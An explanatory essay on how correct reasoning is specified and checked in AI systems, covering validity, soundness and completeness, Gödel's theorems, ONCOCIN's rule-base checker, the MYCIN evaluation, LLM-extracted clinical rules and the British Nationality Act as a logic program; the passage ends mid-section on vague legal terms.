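# How correct reasoning is specified and checked in symbolic and learned AI systems

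## Valid steps, true premises and complete premises

Logic is the study of which conclusions follow from which premises, where a premise is any statement, fact or rule that a piece of reasoning takes as given. Philosophers first developed it to judge human arguments, and it now also provides a standard for computer programs that draw conclusions, such as those that advise doctors, apply a statute, check a mathematician's proof or answer questions in English. When such a program reaches a wrong conclusion, the cause can be any of several unrelated faults, and fixing one does not fix the others. Logicians have exact terms for most of these faults, but "sound" and "complete" mean different things depending on what they describe.

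A lending library is enough to show all of this. It has one rule, "All members may borrow".

### Arguments and their premises

Ann is a member, and all members may borrow, so Ann may borrow. Logicians call this an argument, which consists of premises and a conclusion. An argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. This argument is valid because if Ann may not borrow, then either she is not a member or some member may not borrow, so at least one premise is false.

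An argument is valid if its conclusion would have to be true whenever its premises were true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example of a valid argument with false premises: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. A sound argument is valid and has only true premises, so its conclusion is always true. If Ann's membership lapsed last month, her argument is still valid, but it is not sound because one of its premises is false. The conclusion of an unsound argument may be true or false. If the library also lends to visiting teachers and Ann is one, for example, she may borrow after all. Showing that an argument is unsound therefore removes a reason to believe its conclusion but does not show that the conclusion is false.

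If Dan may borrow, somebody might infer from the library's rule that he is a member. This step is invalid even if Dan is a member, because he could instead be one of the teachers for all the premises show. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example: all popes live at the Vatican, John Paul II lives at the Vatican, so John Paul II is a pope. The encyclopedia treats all three statements as true, but the conclusion does not follow from the premises. A test that compares a reasoner's conclusions with a list of right answers will therefore accept the invalid inference about Dan whenever he is a member.

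For any one person there are four combinations of membership and permission to borrow, and the library's rule excludes exactly one of them.

| Member? | May borrow? | Compatible with "all members may borrow"? |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no |
| no | yes | yes |
| no | no | yes |

The table shows which inferences are valid. Given that Ann is a member, the only compatible row is the one in which she may borrow. Given that Dan may borrow, two rows are compatible, and they differ on whether he is a member. Cara may not borrow, and only the bottom row fits her, so she is not a member, even though nobody has said so and the rule seems at first to run in the other direction.

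The library has no information about Ben. Three rows fit him, and he may borrow in two of them but not in the third, so neither "Ben may borrow" nor "Ben may not borrow" follows. Premises are complete for a question if they are enough to settle it one way or the other, so these premises are incomplete for the question about Ben. Completeness depends on the question, since the same two premises do settle whether Ann may borrow. The correct reply about Ben is that the premises do not settle whether he may borrow. Many computer systems reply "no" instead, under the closed-world assumption, which treats as false anything that cannot be derived from the stored facts and rules.

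People seldom state all their premises, which makes missing ones hard to judge. "Ann is a member, so she may borrow" omits the rule that members may borrow, but anyone who knows the library would accept it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a harder case, "Juan is a bachelor, therefore he is not married". Most logicians hold that validity depends on form alone, and this argument's form, "x is F, therefore x is not G", is not valid in general. Some logicians reply that the speaker relied on an unspoken premise, that all bachelors are unmarried. Others would write the definition of "bachelor" into the sentence. A machine that works on form alone needs one of these repairs before it can draw the conclusion. Whether the original argument was invalid or only abbreviated depends on what speakers are allowed to leave out, which is not a question of logic.

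In standard, or "classical", logic, every sentence follows from contradictory premises. Suppose that a clerk learns of Ann's lapsed membership and adds "Ann is not a member" to the records, but forgets to delete "Ann is a member". No situation makes both sentences true, so no situation makes both true and some further sentence false. By the definition of validity, every sentence therefore follows from the records, including "Dan owes the library a thousand pounds". Logicians call this explosion, and some who object to it have built logics without it, called paraconsistent logics. The clerk's correction also fails to cancel the old conclusion, because adding premises in classical logic never removes a conclusion that already followed. "Ann may borrow" still follows from the contradictory records, along with its opposite, so the clerk has to delete the false premise. No argument from the contradictory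 records is sound, since its premises cannot all be true.

### Proof systems, and the symbols ⊢ and ⊨

Checking every possible situation works for the library because there are so few. Ten independent yes-or-no statements already need a table of 1,024 rows, and if a premise is about all numbers, or all members of some other infinite collection, nobody can write out the table. Logicians therefore also use a proof system, which is a set of inference rules that operate on the written form of sentences, regardless of what the sentences are about. The best-known inference rule is modus ponens, which lets one write down Q given "if P then Q" and P.

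The usual language for this is first-order logic, which has names for objects, letters for properties and relations, and signs for "not", "and", "or", "if … then", "all" and "some". The library's rule becomes ∀x(Mx → Bx) ("for every x, if x is a member, then x may borrow"). Applying the rule to Ann gives Ma → Ba ("if Ann is a member, Ann may borrow"). From this and the other premise, Ma ("Ann is a member"), modus ponens yields Ba ("Ann may borrow").

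Two symbols distinguish what the rules can derive from what actually follows from the premises. Let Γ be a set of premises and φ a conclusion.

- Γ ⊢ φ means that φ is derivable from Γ: the inference rules of the system lead from the premises to φ in a finite number of steps.
- Γ ⊨ φ means that φ follows from Γ: every interpretation that makes all the premises true makes φ true.

An interpretation is the formal counterpart of a "possible situation". It specifies a non-empty collection of objects, which object each name stands for, and which objects have each property or stand in each relation.

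A proof system is sound if it derives only what follows from the premises (if Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ ⊨ φ) and complete if it can derive everything that follows from them (if Γ ⊨ φ, then Γ ⊢ φ). A system can have either property without the other.

*Classical Logic* (2000), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, proves the soundness of first-order logic by showing that no inference rule can lead from truths to a falsehood. One-step derivations therefore preserve truth, and if all derivations of up to n steps do, so do those with n + 1, because the last step also applies one of the rules. This justifies checking a long proof one line at a time. Adding a single invalid rule can destroy soundness. If a programmer adds the rule "from 'if P then Q' and Q, write down P", the system will derive that Dan is a member, and Γ ⊢ φ will hold where Γ ⊨ φ does not.

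Suppose the library's computer has modus ponens as its only inference rule, and the library states its lending rule separately for each person. Two of the premises are "if Cara is a member, Cara may borrow" and "Cara may not borrow". It follows that Cara is not a member, but the computer cannot derive this, because applying modus ponens to the conditional requires the sentence "Cara is a member", which is not available. The system is sound, because everything it derives follows from the premises, but it is incomplete, because it cannot derive everything that follows from them.

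We still need a way to reason from an assumption that fails. One of the fifteen rules in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's proof system lets us conclude that P is false if assuming P leads to both a sentence and its negation. If we assume that Cara is a member, it follows by modus ponens that she may borrow. But according to the premises she may not, so she is not a member.

The computer can't answer "May Ben borrow?" or "Is Cara a member?". These failures look the same from the outside but need different remedies. The premises are enough to answer the question about Cara, so the system needs another inference rule. The question about Ben depends on a fact missing from the premises, which somebody has to find out. An inference rule strong enough to produce an answer about Ben from the existing premises would make the system unsound.

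| Said of | "Sound" means | "Complete" means |
|---|---|---|
| an argument | valid, with premises that are all true | (not in use) |
| a proof system | derives only what follows from the premises | can derive everything that follows from the premises |
| premises | (not in use; one calls them true or false) | enough to settle the question asked |

The table shows how a program with a sound and complete proof system can still lend books to people who should not have them. If it starts from the false premise that Ann is a member, it will derive a false conclusion by valid steps.

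### Three theorems about the limits

Kurt Gödel proved in his doctoral thesis of 1929, and published in 1930, that first-order logic has a complete proof system. David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had asked in their 1928 textbook whether a particular list of axioms and rules was enough to derive every formula that is correct in every domain of objects, and Gödel's completeness theorem showed that it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel* (2007) sketches the proof, which shows that for any first-order formula, either the rules refute it or one can construct an interpretation in which it is true. The rules therefore refute every formula that is false in all interpretations. In the symbols above, whenever Γ ⊨ φ, also Γ ⊢ φ.

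Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that first-order validity is undecidable, meaning that no mechanical procedure can correctly determine in finite time, for every first-order sentence, whether it is true in every interpretation. If a sentence is valid, it has a derivation by the completeness theorem, so a computer that generates all possible derivations one after another will eventually find one. If the sentence is not valid, the search may go on forever, and in general we cannot tell from how long it has run whether a proof will still appear. Checking a finished proof is much easier, and a machine can always complete it.

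Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, of 1931, is about particular sets of axioms, which serve as premises. It states that if a formal system is consistent (it never derives both a statement and its negation), has axioms that a machine can recognise, and allows a certain amount of elementary arithmetic, then some statement in its language can be neither proved nor disproved in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* calls it a misunderstanding to conclude, as people often do, that some truths are unprovable in an absolute sense, because the theorem concerns derivability in one given system, and one can always add the unsettled statement as a new axiom. The enlarged system then has an unsettled statement of its own. Some weaker theories, such as the arithmetic of addition without multiplication, settle every question that one can express in them.

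Gödel's completeness and incompleteness theorems do not contradict each other, because "complete" means something different in each. The completeness theorem is about inference rules, which can derive everything that follows from the axioms. The incompleteness theorem shows that the axioms of arithmetic themselves never settle every arithmetical question. Gödel constructed a statement that is true of the ordinary whole numbers, provided that the system is consistent, but does not follow from the axioms. The same axioms also hold in "non-standard" interpretations, which contain further, infinitely large "numbers" after all the ordinary ones, and the statement is false in some of these. Even a complete proof system should therefore not derive it. Ben's case also has two interpretations that fit the premises and disagree about the answer. One extra fact settles his case, but no consistent list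 of axioms that a machine can recognise will settle all of arithmetic. Church's theorem is compatible with both results, because the rules can reach every consequence even though no procedure can recognise, in every case, that something is not a consequence.

### Written rules and learned behaviour

The definitions so far apply most directly to symbolic systems, in which people write down the premises and inference rules and a program applies them. Anyone can find the lending rule in the library's file and ask whether it is true, and a logician can prove that the inference rules are sound.

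A learned system gets its behaviour from training, in which a program adjusts a very large collection of numbers until the system's outputs match examples or score well on some other measure. The language models behind present-day chatbots are learned systems. Such a model will probably answer correctly that Ann may borrow. But nobody wrote modus ponens into it as a rule that a logician could look up, and a correct answer about Ann does not establish that the model would avoid the bad inference about Dan. People therefore judge learned systems largely by testing them on samples of questions, and they disagree about what would count as reasoning in such a system. Learned and symbolic systems can also work together, as when a language model writes a proof and a symbolic program checks it.

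### Four questions to put to any system

A proof system cannot detect that a premise has been translated into the wrong formula. Suppose the notice at a library door reads "Borrowing: members", and a programmer has to translate it into a language that a machine can check, which logicians call formalisation. The notice could become ∀x(Mx → Bx), all members may borrow, or ∀x(Bx → Mx), only members may borrow. Under the second formula, the inference from "Dan may borrow" to "Dan is a member" is valid, but the inference from "Ann is a member" to "Ann may borrow" is not. A program that checks proofs would approve the step about Dan, correctly, given that formula. Only people who know the library can judge whether the formula is what the library intended.

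In the 1680s, according to the encyclopedia article *First-Order Logic*, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz proposed dividing the study of arguments into a mathematical part and a part concerned with translation. Machines now do much of the mathematical part, but philosophers still disagree about what the translation achieves. On one view described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a formula displays a logical form that the English sentence already had. On another, a formal language is a mathematical model of English that, like a physicist's model of an atom, captures some features and simplifies or ignores the rest. If the second view is right, a proof in the formal language settles a question about the English argument only so far as the model is accurate in the respects that matter.

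Four questions follow, and each calls for a different kind of evidence.

1. Does each step follow? Where the inference rules are explicit, a machine can answer this by going through the proof line by line. Where they are not, someone has to look for a situation that makes the premises true and the conclusion false, as the visiting teachers do for Dan.
2. Are the premises true? No amount of logic will reveal that Ann's membership has lapsed. Somebody has to consult the register, and the register has to be right.
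3. Are they enough? This depends on what people will ask. It takes in missing facts, as with Ben, and missing rules, as when a visiting teacher asks to borrow and the library's only written rule is about members. A system that answers "no" whenever it derives nothing will hide both.
4. Is what was checked what was meant? Answering this takes a person who understands both the formula and the purpose behind it, and who compares the two.

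## ONCOCIN: checking a medical rule base for missing rules

The library had only one written rule, so anyone could see that it did not mention visiting teachers. A medical program may have hundreds of rules, and a missing one is hard to notice. In 1982 three researchers at Stanford University published a program that automatically searched for such gaps in ONCOCIN, a system that advised doctors on cancer treatment.

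### How the rules work

ONCOCIN was an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice by applying if-then rules written by people. An earlier Stanford system, MYCIN, recommended drugs for serious infections, and its rules came mainly from the experience of specialists. ONCOCIN gave advice on patients in experiments that compared cancer treatments, and its builders could take most of its rules from the experiments' written protocols. Each protocol specified the drugs, doses and tests, and was often 40 to 60 pages long. Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues report in *An Expert System for Oncology Protocol Management* that a major cancer centre might use 30 to 60 protocols, and that busy doctors often relied on memory.

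Each rule sets the value of one item, such as a dose, from the values of others. Rule 75, for example, applies to the drugs in two combinations used to treat Hodgkin's disease. It sets the dose at 75 per cent of the previous one if doctors stopped the last cycle of treatment early, a new cycle is starting, and the patient's blood counts give no reason to lower the dose.

To find a drug's dose, the program looks for rules that apply to that drug and conclude something about its dose. If it finds Rule 75 but does not yet know whether the blood counts call for a lower dose, it looks for rules that determine this. Those rules may need a laboratory result that the program has to request from the doctor. Working back from the question to the data is called backward chaining. In forward chaining, a newly entered laboratory result triggers the rules that use it. MYCIN worked mostly backward, while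 ONCOCIN mixed the two.

Every time a rule fires, the program applies modus ponens. MYCIN complicated this by attaching weights to uncertain conclusions, but the version of ONCOCIN that the Stanford group checked treated all its values as certain. Its steps were therefore valid as long as the program applied the rules correctly, and the quality of its advice depended on whether the rules were correct and complete.

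### A table with an empty row

Suppose a clinic sets the dose of a drug by two attributes: the patient's white blood cell count (normal, low or very low) and whether the patient has had radiation in the last month. The rules in this example are invented.

| White cell count | Recent radiation? | Dose | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal | no | full | 1 |
| normal | yes | three quarters | 2 |
| low | no | three quarters | 3 |
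| low | yes | half | 4 |
| very low | yes | none | 5 |
| very low | no | ? | |

Three values times two values make six cases, and the five rules leave one without an answer. Whoever wrote Rule 5 probably had in mind the patient in the worst condition and forgot the one whose count is very low for some other reason. A rule set is covering if at least one rule applies in every case that can arise, so this rule set is not covering. The clinic could add a sixth rule or shorten Rule 5 to "if the count is very low, give no dose", which covers both bottom rows.

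The program that Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe describe in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* builds tables like this from the rules themselves. It first groups the rules so that each group contains only those that conclude about the same item in the same context, for example the dose of one drug within one drug combination. For each group it collects every attribute that appears in the rules' conditions, and lists all combinations of their values along with the conclusion that the rules give for each. Then it searches the table for four kinds of trouble:

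- Conflict: two rules apply in the same case and give different results.
- Redundancy: two rules apply in the same case and give the same result.
- Subsumption: two rules give the same result, but one has extra conditions, so that whenever it applies the other does too.
- Missing rules: a case needs a result and no rule supplies one.

Only a conflict is certain to be an error. Redundancy does no harm in ONCOCIN until somebody corrects one of the two rules and overlooks the other. In a system like MYCIN, which adds up weights, a redundant rule makes the system count the same evidence twice. An expert may also have deliberately written a subsumed rule in such a system, so that the narrower rule adds a little extra weight.

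Suwa and colleagues show the program's output for cytoxan, a drug in the combination called CVP, after someone added one rule and deleted another. The rules used three attributes with two relevant values each, which makes eight cases.

| Case | Blood counts call for a lower dose? | First chemotherapy cycle? | First cycle after radiation? | Rules that apply | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | yes | 80 (default: 76) | none |
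| 2 | yes | yes | yes | 67 and 667, same dose | redundant |
| 3 | no | yes | no | default: 76 | none |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | | missing |
| 5 | no | no | yes | 82 (default: 76) | none |
| 6 | yes | no | yes | 69 and 600, different doses | conflict |
| 7 | no | no | no | default: 76 | none |
| 8 | yes | no | no | | missing |

Rule 76 is a default rule, which the program tries only after all the ordinary rules have failed, so it does not conflict with Rule 80 in case 1. In case 6, Rule 69 lowers the dose because of the blood counts and Rule 600 does not. Rule 600 looks like the mistake, because it gives the same dose that Rule 82 gives to patients with good counts, but the checker cannot choose between Rules 69 and 600. For each of the two empty rows, the checker writes out the conditions of the rule that seems to be missing and leaves the dose blank for the expert to fill in.

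The Stanford group ran the checker periodically while building ONCOCIN. It found gaps in the rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. It also found conflicting and redundant rules, generally because someone had given a rule the wrong context, which put it in the wrong table. Once, the program proposed a rule for a combination that made no medical sense, and in discussing why, the builders realised that several yes-or-no attributes were really values of a single attribute. Both specialists and programmers found the tables much easier to read than a list of rules. These findings come from the builders' own account, which gives no counts, so we can't tell from it how many gaps there were or how many the checker missed.

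### Many cases, some of them impossible

The number of possible cases is the product of the number of values each attribute can take. Ten attributes with three values each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 cases, and twenty give about 3.5 billion. Nobody has to write that many rules, because a rule covers every case that meets its conditions. With ten three-valued attributes, a rule that mentions only two of them covers 3⁸ = 6,561 cases, since the other eight can take any value. But somebody still has to check that the rules together cover every case, and a person can't do that reliably by reading through the rules when there are this many cases.

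ONCOCIN's checker kept its tables small by treating each group of rules separately and merging values that no rule distinguished. The chemotherapy cycle could be any whole number, but the cytoxan rules mentioned only the number 1, so their table needed just "1" and "other". Later programs avoid listing the cases at all. In *Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables* (2016), Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues treat each attribute in a business decision table as a dimension and each rule as a box that spans the values it accepts. Two rules overlap where their boxes do, and a rule is missing wherever no box fills the space. The researchers tested their algorithms on large tables derived from lending data.

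Many of the combinations in a full table cannot occur. A later version of the Stanford article, *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, gives the examples of pregnant males, whom the definition rules out, and alcoholic infants, whom circumstances rule out. Sex and pregnancy make four combinations, one of which is impossible, so if both are attributes in a larger table, a quarter of its rows need no rule. The 1982 checker treated every combination as needing a rule, which produced false alarms. Its developers wanted experts to mark these and planned to store the reasons, so that later tables would leave those rows out. If a stored reason is wrong, leaving out the rows will hide a real gap.

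### What a full table leaves open

A rule set can cover every case and still give bad advice. If the invented clinic's Rule 4 said "double" instead of "half", the checker would not report the error, because the change would add no gaps to the table. The checker can detect a false rule only when that rule conflicts with another. Otherwise, someone has to compare the rule with the protocol. That comparison shows only whether the rule states what the protocol prescribes. The doctors were running the experiment to find out whether the prescribed treatment was the best one.

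The checker also cannot detect a condition that every rule omits, because it takes the table's columns from the rules. If a patient's kidney function matters to the dose but no rule mentions it, the table will have no column for it and no empty row to reveal the omission. TEIRESIAS, an earlier tool for MYCIN, looked for missing conditions by comparing each new rule with existing rules about the same item and pointing out conditions that those rules usually had. It could detect that a new rule left out kidney function if most of the existing rules mentioned it, but not if none did.

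Default rules can also fill in a table for cases that no one has considered. ONCOCIN had a default, Rule 78, that applied to patients on any drug when their blood counts called for a lower dose. As worded, it would supply an answer in both empty cytoxan rows. Those answers may be medically correct, but the table doesn't show whether they are.

Suwa and colleagues' other printed example makes this more worrying. The checker reported no problems with the rules for the drug DTIC. Rule 33 cuts the dose to 25 per cent if the white cell count (in thousands) is at least 1.5 and below 2.0, Rule 24 cuts it to 50 per cent in the band just above, and the default is 100 per cent. Neither rule applies to a count of 1.2, so by this table alone the patients with the fewest white cells would get the full dose. ONCOCIN may have had other rules that postponed treatment at such counts, but the table does not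 show whether it did, because the checker examines each group of rules on its own.

### Judging the advice instead of the rules

Another way to evaluate a system is to judge its advice without examining its rules. An early evaluation of MYCIN did this for blood infections, but the results were hard to interpret because the judges were not blinded and disagreed about the best treatment. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, first published in 1979) used a more careful design for meningitis.

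A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records, making sure to include viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous infections. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment each patient had actually received made a tenth prescription for each case. Eight specialists from other institutions rated each prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. They saw the prescriptions in random order and a standard format, and did not know who had written each one or that some came from a computer program.

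| Prescriber | Ratings of "equivalent" or "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases in which most judges accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
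| Specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest rating, and the five specialists averaged 55.5 per cent. Overall, the ratings of the ten prescribers differed by more than chance would readily explain (p < 0.01), but MYCIN led the best-rated specialist by only two ratings out of 80. The safer conclusion is that MYCIN did about as well as the specialists on these cases, rather than better.

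The study's two standards sometimes gave different results. Specialist 5 never missed a treatable infection but had the second-lowest rating. The judges also disagreed with one another. For one case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN and four of the eight judges prescribed penicillin, while the other four judges added a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. Because some of the shortfall comes from such disagreement, a score of 65 per cent does not mean that the advice was wrong 35 per cent of the time.

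The ONCOCIN checker partly answers the third of the four questions one can ask about any system, whether the premises are enough. It checks every combination in the table, but only for the attributes that the rules mention. Specialists have to judge whether the rules are true, and Suwa and colleagues set aside whether the program applies them correctly as a matter of ordinary debugging. The MYCIN study tests the whole system at once. A false rule, a missing rule, a faulty step or a mistranslated piece of expertise could each have led to a bad prescription that the judges could notice, even if the cause was an omission that no table would reveal. But the judges saw only the prescriptions, so their ratings can't identify which part was at fault or rule out two errors that cancelled out. The study also covered only ten patients, which Yu and colleagues call its main limitation, although they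 add that the program had been run on several hundred other cases.

### Rules written by language models

Writing the rules by hand was the slow part, and researchers now use language models for some of it. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to translate British guidelines on diagnosing cancer into formal rules, 40 for pancreatic cancer and 56 for lung cancer. They checked the rules using both of the older kinds of evidence. Three clinicians compared each rule with its source text, and the researchers ran the pancreatic rules on 20 written patient cases.

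The clinicians judged most of the translations correct. The most common error was omitting something, such as the word "urgent", from an otherwise plausible rule. On the 20 patient cases, 89 per cent of the program's recommendations agreed with a clinician-validated reference, but the program produced only 77 per cent of the recommendations in that reference. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of these errors to the step in which the model extracted facts about the patient, rather than to the rules. The cases triggered only about 64 per cent of the rules, so the clinicians' judgement is the only evidence of whether the rest are correct.

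*Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) reports a similar weakness. An expert checked 565 rules that language models had extracted and found that about a fifth needed correction. More than half of the errors consisted of lost context. For instance, a recommendation from a section on type 2 diabetes could become a rule that does not require the patient to have diabetes.

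A coverage check is poorly suited to finding a rule that has lost a condition. Such a rule applies to more cases than it should, so it fills rows that should be empty or belong to another rule, and the rule set looks more complete than it is. The checker will detect the error only if the rule now conflicts with another one. An automatic check therefore finds a missing rule more easily than a partly incorrect one. Gupta and colleagues argue that a partly incorrect rule is easier to inspect and correct than a missing one, which is plausible for a clinician who can compare the rule with the guideline.

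*MedGuideX* (2026) uses a language model to check whether each decision tree extracted from a guideline is complete and whether every branch leads to an output. The model can also check whether the source text supports the attributes in the tree, which the 1982 program could not do. But ONCOCIN's checker went through every combination in its table, while a language model can report that nothing is missing without having done so.

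## British nationality law and Robodebt: legal rules run as programs

A statute already consists largely of rules, whereas ONCOCIN's builders had to turn hospital protocols into rules. In the summer of 1983, a group at Imperial College London began running a statute as a program. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri et al., 1986) describes how they translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages. They chose the Act because it was controversial, fairly self-contained and too new for courts to have interpreted it. Three decades later, the Australian government applied a much simpler rule to welfare recipients' records. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, unlawfully claimed debts from about 433,000 people.

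### From section 1(1) to a derivation

Under section 1(1) of the British Nationality Act 1981, a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, the father or mother is a British citizen or is settled in the country. The Act came into force on 1 January 1983, and "after" includes that day.

The Imperial College group wrote its rules in a form of logic that the programming language Prolog can run. Each rule has exactly one conclusion and any number of conditions. In simplified wording, section 1(1) becomes:

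- A person acquires British citizenship on date d if the person's birthplace is in the United Kingdom, the date of birth is d, d is no earlier than 1 January 1983, and the person has a qualifying parent on d.
- A person has a qualifying parent on d if one of the parents is a British citizen on d.
- A person has a qualifying parent on d if one of the parents is settled in the United Kingdom on d.

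Two more rules state that a mother is a parent and that a father is a parent. Any reader of the Act knows this, but the program cannot use it unless someone writes it down.

Sergot and colleagues print a session about a man called William and his son Peter, who was born in the United Kingdom on 3 May 1983. On the last day before the Act came into force, William was a "citizen of the United Kingdom and Colonies", an older status, and had the right to live in Britain. Put in order from facts to conclusion, the reasoning runs like this:

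1. Section 11(1) gave British citizenship on 1 January 1983 to people in William's position, unless an exception applied. The program finds no exception, so William became a British citizen that day.
2. William was alive on 3 May 1983, and nothing shows that he had lost his citizenship, so he was a British citizen when Peter was born.
3. William is Peter's father and therefore his parent, so Peter had a qualifying parent on 3 May 1983.
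4. Peter's place and date of birth meet the other conditions of section 1(1), so he acquired British citizenship at birth.
5. On 16 January 1984, the date in the question, Peter was alive and had neither renounced his citizenship nor lost it by official decision, so he was a British citizen.

The program works backward from the question, as MYCIN mostly did, and asks the user for facts as it needs them. The user can ask why the program needs a fact or how it reached a conclusion, and the program prints the relevant rule.

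### If the file does not name the parents

Suppose an office has to decide from Peter's file alone, and the file gives his place and date of birth but leaves his parents' details blank. Step 3 is no longer available, and nothing in the file suggests another route to citizenship, so "Peter is a British citizen" does not follow. "Peter is not a British citizen" does not follow either, because the same file would fit a boy with a British father and a boy whose parents were both tourists. The premises are incomplete, so the correct answer is "unknown", but a program using the closed-world assumption would answer "not a citizen".

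Reiter's *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977) defines the closed-world assumption as follows. DB is the set of stored facts and rules, and Pc is a simple statement that the named objects c have the property or relation P. For every Pc that cannot be derived from DB (DB ⊬ Pc), the definition adds the negation ¬Pc. The closed-world answers are whatever follows from DB and all these negations together.

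One of Reiter's examples is a school with four teachers (a, b, c and d) and three students (A, B and C). The database lists who teaches whom: a teaches A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. If someone asks who does not teach B, ordinary logic gives no names, because the database lists only who does teach whom. The closed-world assumption gives c and d, as most people would expect. Without the assumption, the school would also have to record the eight pairs that are false. In most databases the false statements far outnumber the true ones, so people store only the true ones. A traveller makes the same assumption when he finds no entry for a flight from Vancouver to Toulouse and concludes that the airline has none.

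The closed-world assumption can also make a consistent database contradictory. If a library's records state only that Fay or Gus has a certain book, then neither "Fay has it" nor "Gus has it" can be derived. The assumption therefore adds the negation of both, which contradicts the record. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a consistent database without such either-or conclusions.

### What a failed search proves

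Nobody could list all those negations for a large database, so Prolog instead tries every way of proving Q and accepts "not Q" if they all fail. This is called negation as failure. It depends on the search ending, and a Prolog search can loop forever.

Inferring "not Q" from a failed search is not a valid step from the stored premises alone, as Peter's blank file shows. Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, found a larger set of premises from which it is valid, the "completed" database. One obtains it by reading the rules for each property as a full definition, so that "if" becomes "if and only if". Take the library from the first section, with Ann (a) as its only recorded member and "all members may borrow" as its only rule. The completed database contains:

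- ∀x(Mx ↔ x = a): somebody is a member if and only if that person is Ann.
- ∀x(Bx ↔ Mx): somebody may borrow if and only if that person is a member.

The completed database also contains the assumption that different names stand for different people. Ben is therefore not Ann, so he is not a member and may not borrow, and every step is valid. Clark showed that negation as failure is sound, meaning that any statement it treats as false is false according to the completed database. *Completeness of the Negation as Failure Rule* (Jaffar et al., 1983) proved the converse for rules without negated conditions. If the completed database implies that a simple statement about named objects is false, negation as failure can establish that it is false.

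These theorems justify the computer's "no" only for someone who accepts the completed database as true. The library's completed database is false, because visiting teachers may borrow too. Completion turned the true statement "all members may borrow" into "members, and only members, may borrow", which nobody at the library had said.

The completed database also explains why adding a fact to the records can remove an old conclusion, even though adding a premise in classical logic never does. If the clerk records that Ben (b) has joined the library, the first formula above becomes ∀x(Mx ↔ x = a ∨ x = b), and "Ben may not borrow" no longer follows. The new record replaces a premise of the completed database rather than adding one. Logicians call reasoning non-monotonic if new information can remove its conclusions.

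### Abandoned babies and the meaning of silence

Section 1(2) of the Act treats a newborn baby found abandoned in the United Kingdom as born there to a qualifying parent, "unless the contrary is shown". If nothing is known about the parents, the baby is therefore a citizen. The closed-world assumption gave the opposite answer for Peter's blank file. Logic doesn't determine which answer an official should give when information is missing, so Parliament chose one for abandoned babies.

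The Imperial College group found section 1(2) hard to translate. A first attempt made the baby a citizen if it was not the case that the baby was not born to a qualifying parent. If Prolog treats both "nots" as failure to prove, then when the parents are unknown it finds no qualifying parent and derives that the baby was not born to one. The outer "not" then fails, so the rule denies citizenship under section 1(2) to every abandoned baby with unknown parents, the very children Parliament wrote the section to protect.

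The group defined "not born to a qualifying parent" to require positive evidence. The program must have the identities of both the father and the mother, and must prove that neither was a citizen or settled. If either parent is unknown, the program can't prove this, and the baby is a citizen. Ideally, further rules would have determined when a parent was neither a citizen nor settled, but there were too many possibilities to cover, so the user has to supply that information.

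If the parents later turn up, and neither was a citizen or settled at the time of the birth, the program has to withdraw its conclusion that the child is British. Sergot and colleagues remark that the drafters do not seem to have foreseen this, since the Act makes no provision for it. The translation therefore exposed a gap in the law as well as difficulties in the program.

### When the assumption is safe

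Reiter points out that anyone who uses the closed-world assumption presumes there are no gaps in what is known about the subject. Suppose that giving up citizenship takes effect only when an office registers it. If the register is up to date and Peter isn't in it, he has not given up his citizenship. But a blank space for a father's name doesn't show that a child has no father, because every child has one.

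The rules have to be complete too, because even a full register of people would not help if a rule that had been left out applied to one of them. Negation as failure often suits exceptions, since it is natural to assume that an exception does not apply to someone unless it can be shown to apply. It also suits terms for which the Act lists every case. But Sergot and colleagues point out that it would be wrong to conclude "not a citizen" if the person might have become a citizen outside the Act, and that finding every legal provision that bears on a case is notoriously difficult.

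The office could let the program answer "unknown". This would avoid the false denial, but somebody would still have to find out who Peter's parents are. Sergot and colleagues note another drawback, which is that programs using ordinary negation may need all of first-order logic, making them much slower.

### Vague terms, discretion and the objections

The Act contains phrases such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English" without defining them. The group chose the simplest option, which was to have the program assume that such a condition holds and state the assumption in its answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". This makes the assumption explicit, but somebody else must still decide the hardest part of such a case. Some of the questions the user must answer are also legal questions. In Peter's case, the user had to say whether William had the right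 of abode under the Immigration Act 1971, a separate statute.

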